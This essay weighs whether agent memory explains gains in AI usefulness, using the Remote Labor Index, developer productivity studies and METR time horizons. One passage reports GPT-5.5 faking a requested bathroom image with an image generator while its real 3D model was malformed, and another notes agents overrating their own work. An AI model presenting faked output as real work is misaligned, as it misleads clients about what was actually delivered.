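The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that professionals were paid to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. Together they represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, so the average project took about 25 hours and cost nearly $600. The automation rate is the share of projects where human judges rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

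When the index came out, the best agent completed six of the projects, or 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 38, or 15.8 percent, less than eight months later. Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 4.2 percent, and Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent.

This sixfold rise is the closest thing to a jump in any of these measures, but persistent memory can hardly have caused it, because each project has its own brief and files and doesn't depend on the agent's work for earlier clients. The Center for AI Safety also changed much more than the model. In the newer tests, an agent could work for up to 24 hours on a desktop with over 30 professional programs, while a second agent criticized its work and sent it back for revision. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

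Fable 5 fell short on 84 percent of the projects even though the client had supplied a full brief, so forgetting the client can't have been the main reason. Its design for an engagement ring looked good at first glance but had crude prongs. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a requested picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its actual 3D model was malformed. Agents also did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, which suggests that losing track of long work wasn't the main problem either, although an agent may need only minutes for something that takes a person hours.

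These results contradict the premise that models already have the other abilities a job requires, at least for this kind of work in mid-2026. The scores predate GPT-6 and Fable 5.2, which would presumably do better. Even perfect scores wouldn't settle whether memory is what agents are missing, because the tasks are well defined and self-contained. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that such tasks can't show that AI could take over a whole profession.

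Fable 5 was also still poor value for money. If it used its full $150 on every attempt, each acceptable project would cost about $950, more than the average professional charged. Many attempts would cost less, but this figure leaves out the time a client would spend finding the acceptable projects. The freelance market seems to be changing rather than disappearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours.

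We can learn even less about memory from company revenue. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that revenue at the leading AI companies grew at historically fast rates in 2025, and estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026. But the big developers include memory in the same products as their models, so sales figures can't separate the two. A survey could separate them by asking users how much money they would accept to give up memory alone.

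### More code, but fewer extra releases

Software companies have used agents more than most, so their output should show a jump early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Their pull requests (proposed code changes) doubled, and the share later reversed didn't rise.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The order raised output by only about 9 percent. Output began to rise when each developer started using AI, and it doubled after about nine months of use. Some of the increase may also have come from longer hours, since developers were active on about one more day a month and the share of activity outside working hours rose from 7 to 11 percent.

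Nine months of gradual improvement is hard to reconcile with a sudden jump. It could reflect an agent's notes getting better with time, developers learning to use the tools, or models improving in the meantime. Comparing early and late adopters could help separate these explanations. If late adopters doubled their output sooner, better models or tools were probably responsible. If both groups needed nine months, the cause was more likely something that builds up with use, such as skill or notes.

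The value of the code seems to have grown less than the amount. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40 percent. The total gain was 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent.

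They attribute the difference to people. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code and publish the result, and faster coding doesn't speed up these steps much. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value far below 1 means that each is of little use without more of the other. A standard formula shows what it implies. If A is the amount of AI-assisted coding, H is human effort and both matter equally:

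output = (½ × A^ρ + ½ × H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3

If coding rises to 2.8 times its old level while human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24 percent. Even unlimited coding would raise it by just 26 percent. If AI could fully replace the human effort, the same increase in coding would raise output by 90 percent. Giving coding and human effort equal weight is only an assumption, but the 24 percent gain is close to the 30 percent rise in releases.

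Review is one such human step, and some developers skip it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations involved in AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about 8 points lower, and it fell below 30 percent for contributors the paper calls fleet operators. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people seem to account for it.

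Better memory could relieve part of this bottleneck. A reviewer would have less to check if the agent remembered why the accountants' export rounds differently. But memory can't create customers, and Demirer and colleagues found that four large app marketplaces had a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total use.

### The surge in coding agents

The best candidate for a jump is the period between late 2025 and early 2026, when many programmers began handing whole tasks to agents. METR had trouble finding developers who would still work without AI, and OpenClaw spread within weeks. In the AI organizations' public code, the share of pull requests with traces of AI use rose from zero in early 2024 to 17 percent by the end of the study. The true share must be higher because much AI use leaves no trace.

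In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 2.4-fold in two and a half months. A doubling time of 89 days would have produced 1.8-fold growth, so the increase was fast but far short of a jump. Its size is also uncertain, since the 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

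Memory improved shortly before the surge, when Anthropic released its memory tool in September 2025. But coding agents could already read instruction files, and in the later test by Gloaguen and colleagues, human-written files raised success by only about 2 points. Notes may have been necessary for much of the new work, but they hadn't improved enough to explain why so many people changed their habits.

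Reliability had improved a great deal. If an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, with a half-life equal to its time horizon, its chance of finishing a one-hour task is 0.5^(1/h), where h is the horizon in hours.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Failures on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | 13% |
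| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 6% |

On these estimates, agents went from failing one task in four to failing about one in eighteen in six months. Real failures are less evenly spread. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Still, a programmer who had given up on agents in the summer could reasonably have changed her mind by February. Steady progress can change usage suddenly in this way, just as easier briefing made more tasks worth handing over.

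Epoch AI's index is compatible with this explanation because many programmers used Anthropic's models, and the improvement was abrupt for people who stayed with Claude. Those models gained less than 3 points between February and August 2025, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.1, and more than 10 points in the next six months, up to Opus 4.6. The best score across all companies rose steadily, and Anthropic had been catching up. Opus 4.5 scored the same as GPT-5, which was more than three months older.

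Better harnesses probably also contributed. The Center for AI Safety found that adding a second agent to critique the work improved results on freelance projects, since agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. Anthropic saw a similar benefit from its planner and tester. Neither result shows how much everyday harnesses improved between the summer and the winter. Companies also tune their models and harnesses to work together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

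Price also affects how much people use agents, and it was probably one reason for OpenClaw's decline. But lower prices alone wouldn't persuade a company to accept code that fails one time in four. Of the four explanations, reliability fits the timing best and has the most direct evidence, with harnesses second. Memory and price look more like conditions for the surge than causes of it.

### Replies open to defenders

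Patel could answer that real memory still hasn't arrived, because saved notes are no substitute for learning on the job. This answer is testable if its supporters say in advance what would count, for example by predicting that a model trained on an editor's corrections will clearly beat the same model with good notes. It becomes untestable if they call a memory real only once it has produced a jump. Even if the answer is right, agents have become much more useful without real memory, so their usefulness didn't depend entirely on it. Patel has taken a more gradual view since December 2025 and already accepts this.

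Another answer is that firms need time to reorganize. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, describes a survey in which 78 percent of firms used AI. Executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the past three years, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. The nine months that developers needed to double their output also suggest a delay. If firms do need time, new ones that organize their work around agents from the start should benefit from better memory sooner than old ones. But unless we specify in advance how long reorganization should take, we could explain any disappointing result by saying that firms need more time. And if reorganization takes years, even a sudden improvement in memory would raise output gradually.

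Defenders might also say that memory helps only alongside other abilities. There is good evidence for this, since files helped Fable 5 three times as much as Opus 4.8 in Slay the Spire. Researchers could test it on office work by giving several generations of models the same notes and checking whether newer models benefit more. But defenders would have to name the other abilities beforehand, or they could blame every failure of memory on another missing ability.

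This last reply also implies that the "missing piece" is whichever one arrives second. If an agent needs both notes and reliability, its usefulness jumps once it has both. Coding agents had notes first, so reliability appeared to be the missing piece. If an office got a reliable agent before anyone there had written anything down, memory would appear to be the missing piece instead.

### Why the dates can't settle it

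ChatGPT began using past chats in April 2025, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3. Anthropic released its memory tool in the same month as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-6 Astra arrived with a new way to keep notes in Codex. A customer whose work improved after any of these releases couldn't tell whether the memory feature or the new model had helped.

ChatGPT's memory also improved in stages, with better recall in each of three versions over two years, and users adopted each version at different times. Even a large total benefit would produce no sudden change when spread out like this. The lack of a jump therefore counts against the prediction that usefulness would rise suddenly, but it is weak evidence of how useful memory is.

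A company could measure this directly by randomly choosing, for each task, whether an agent gets its saved notes, while keeping the model and harness fixed. METR used the same method to test whether access to AI helped developers. Its 246 tasks gave a margin of error of plus or minus 18.5 percentage points. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about 14 times as many tasks, or roughly 3,400, which a company with 800 developers could collect in a week or two.
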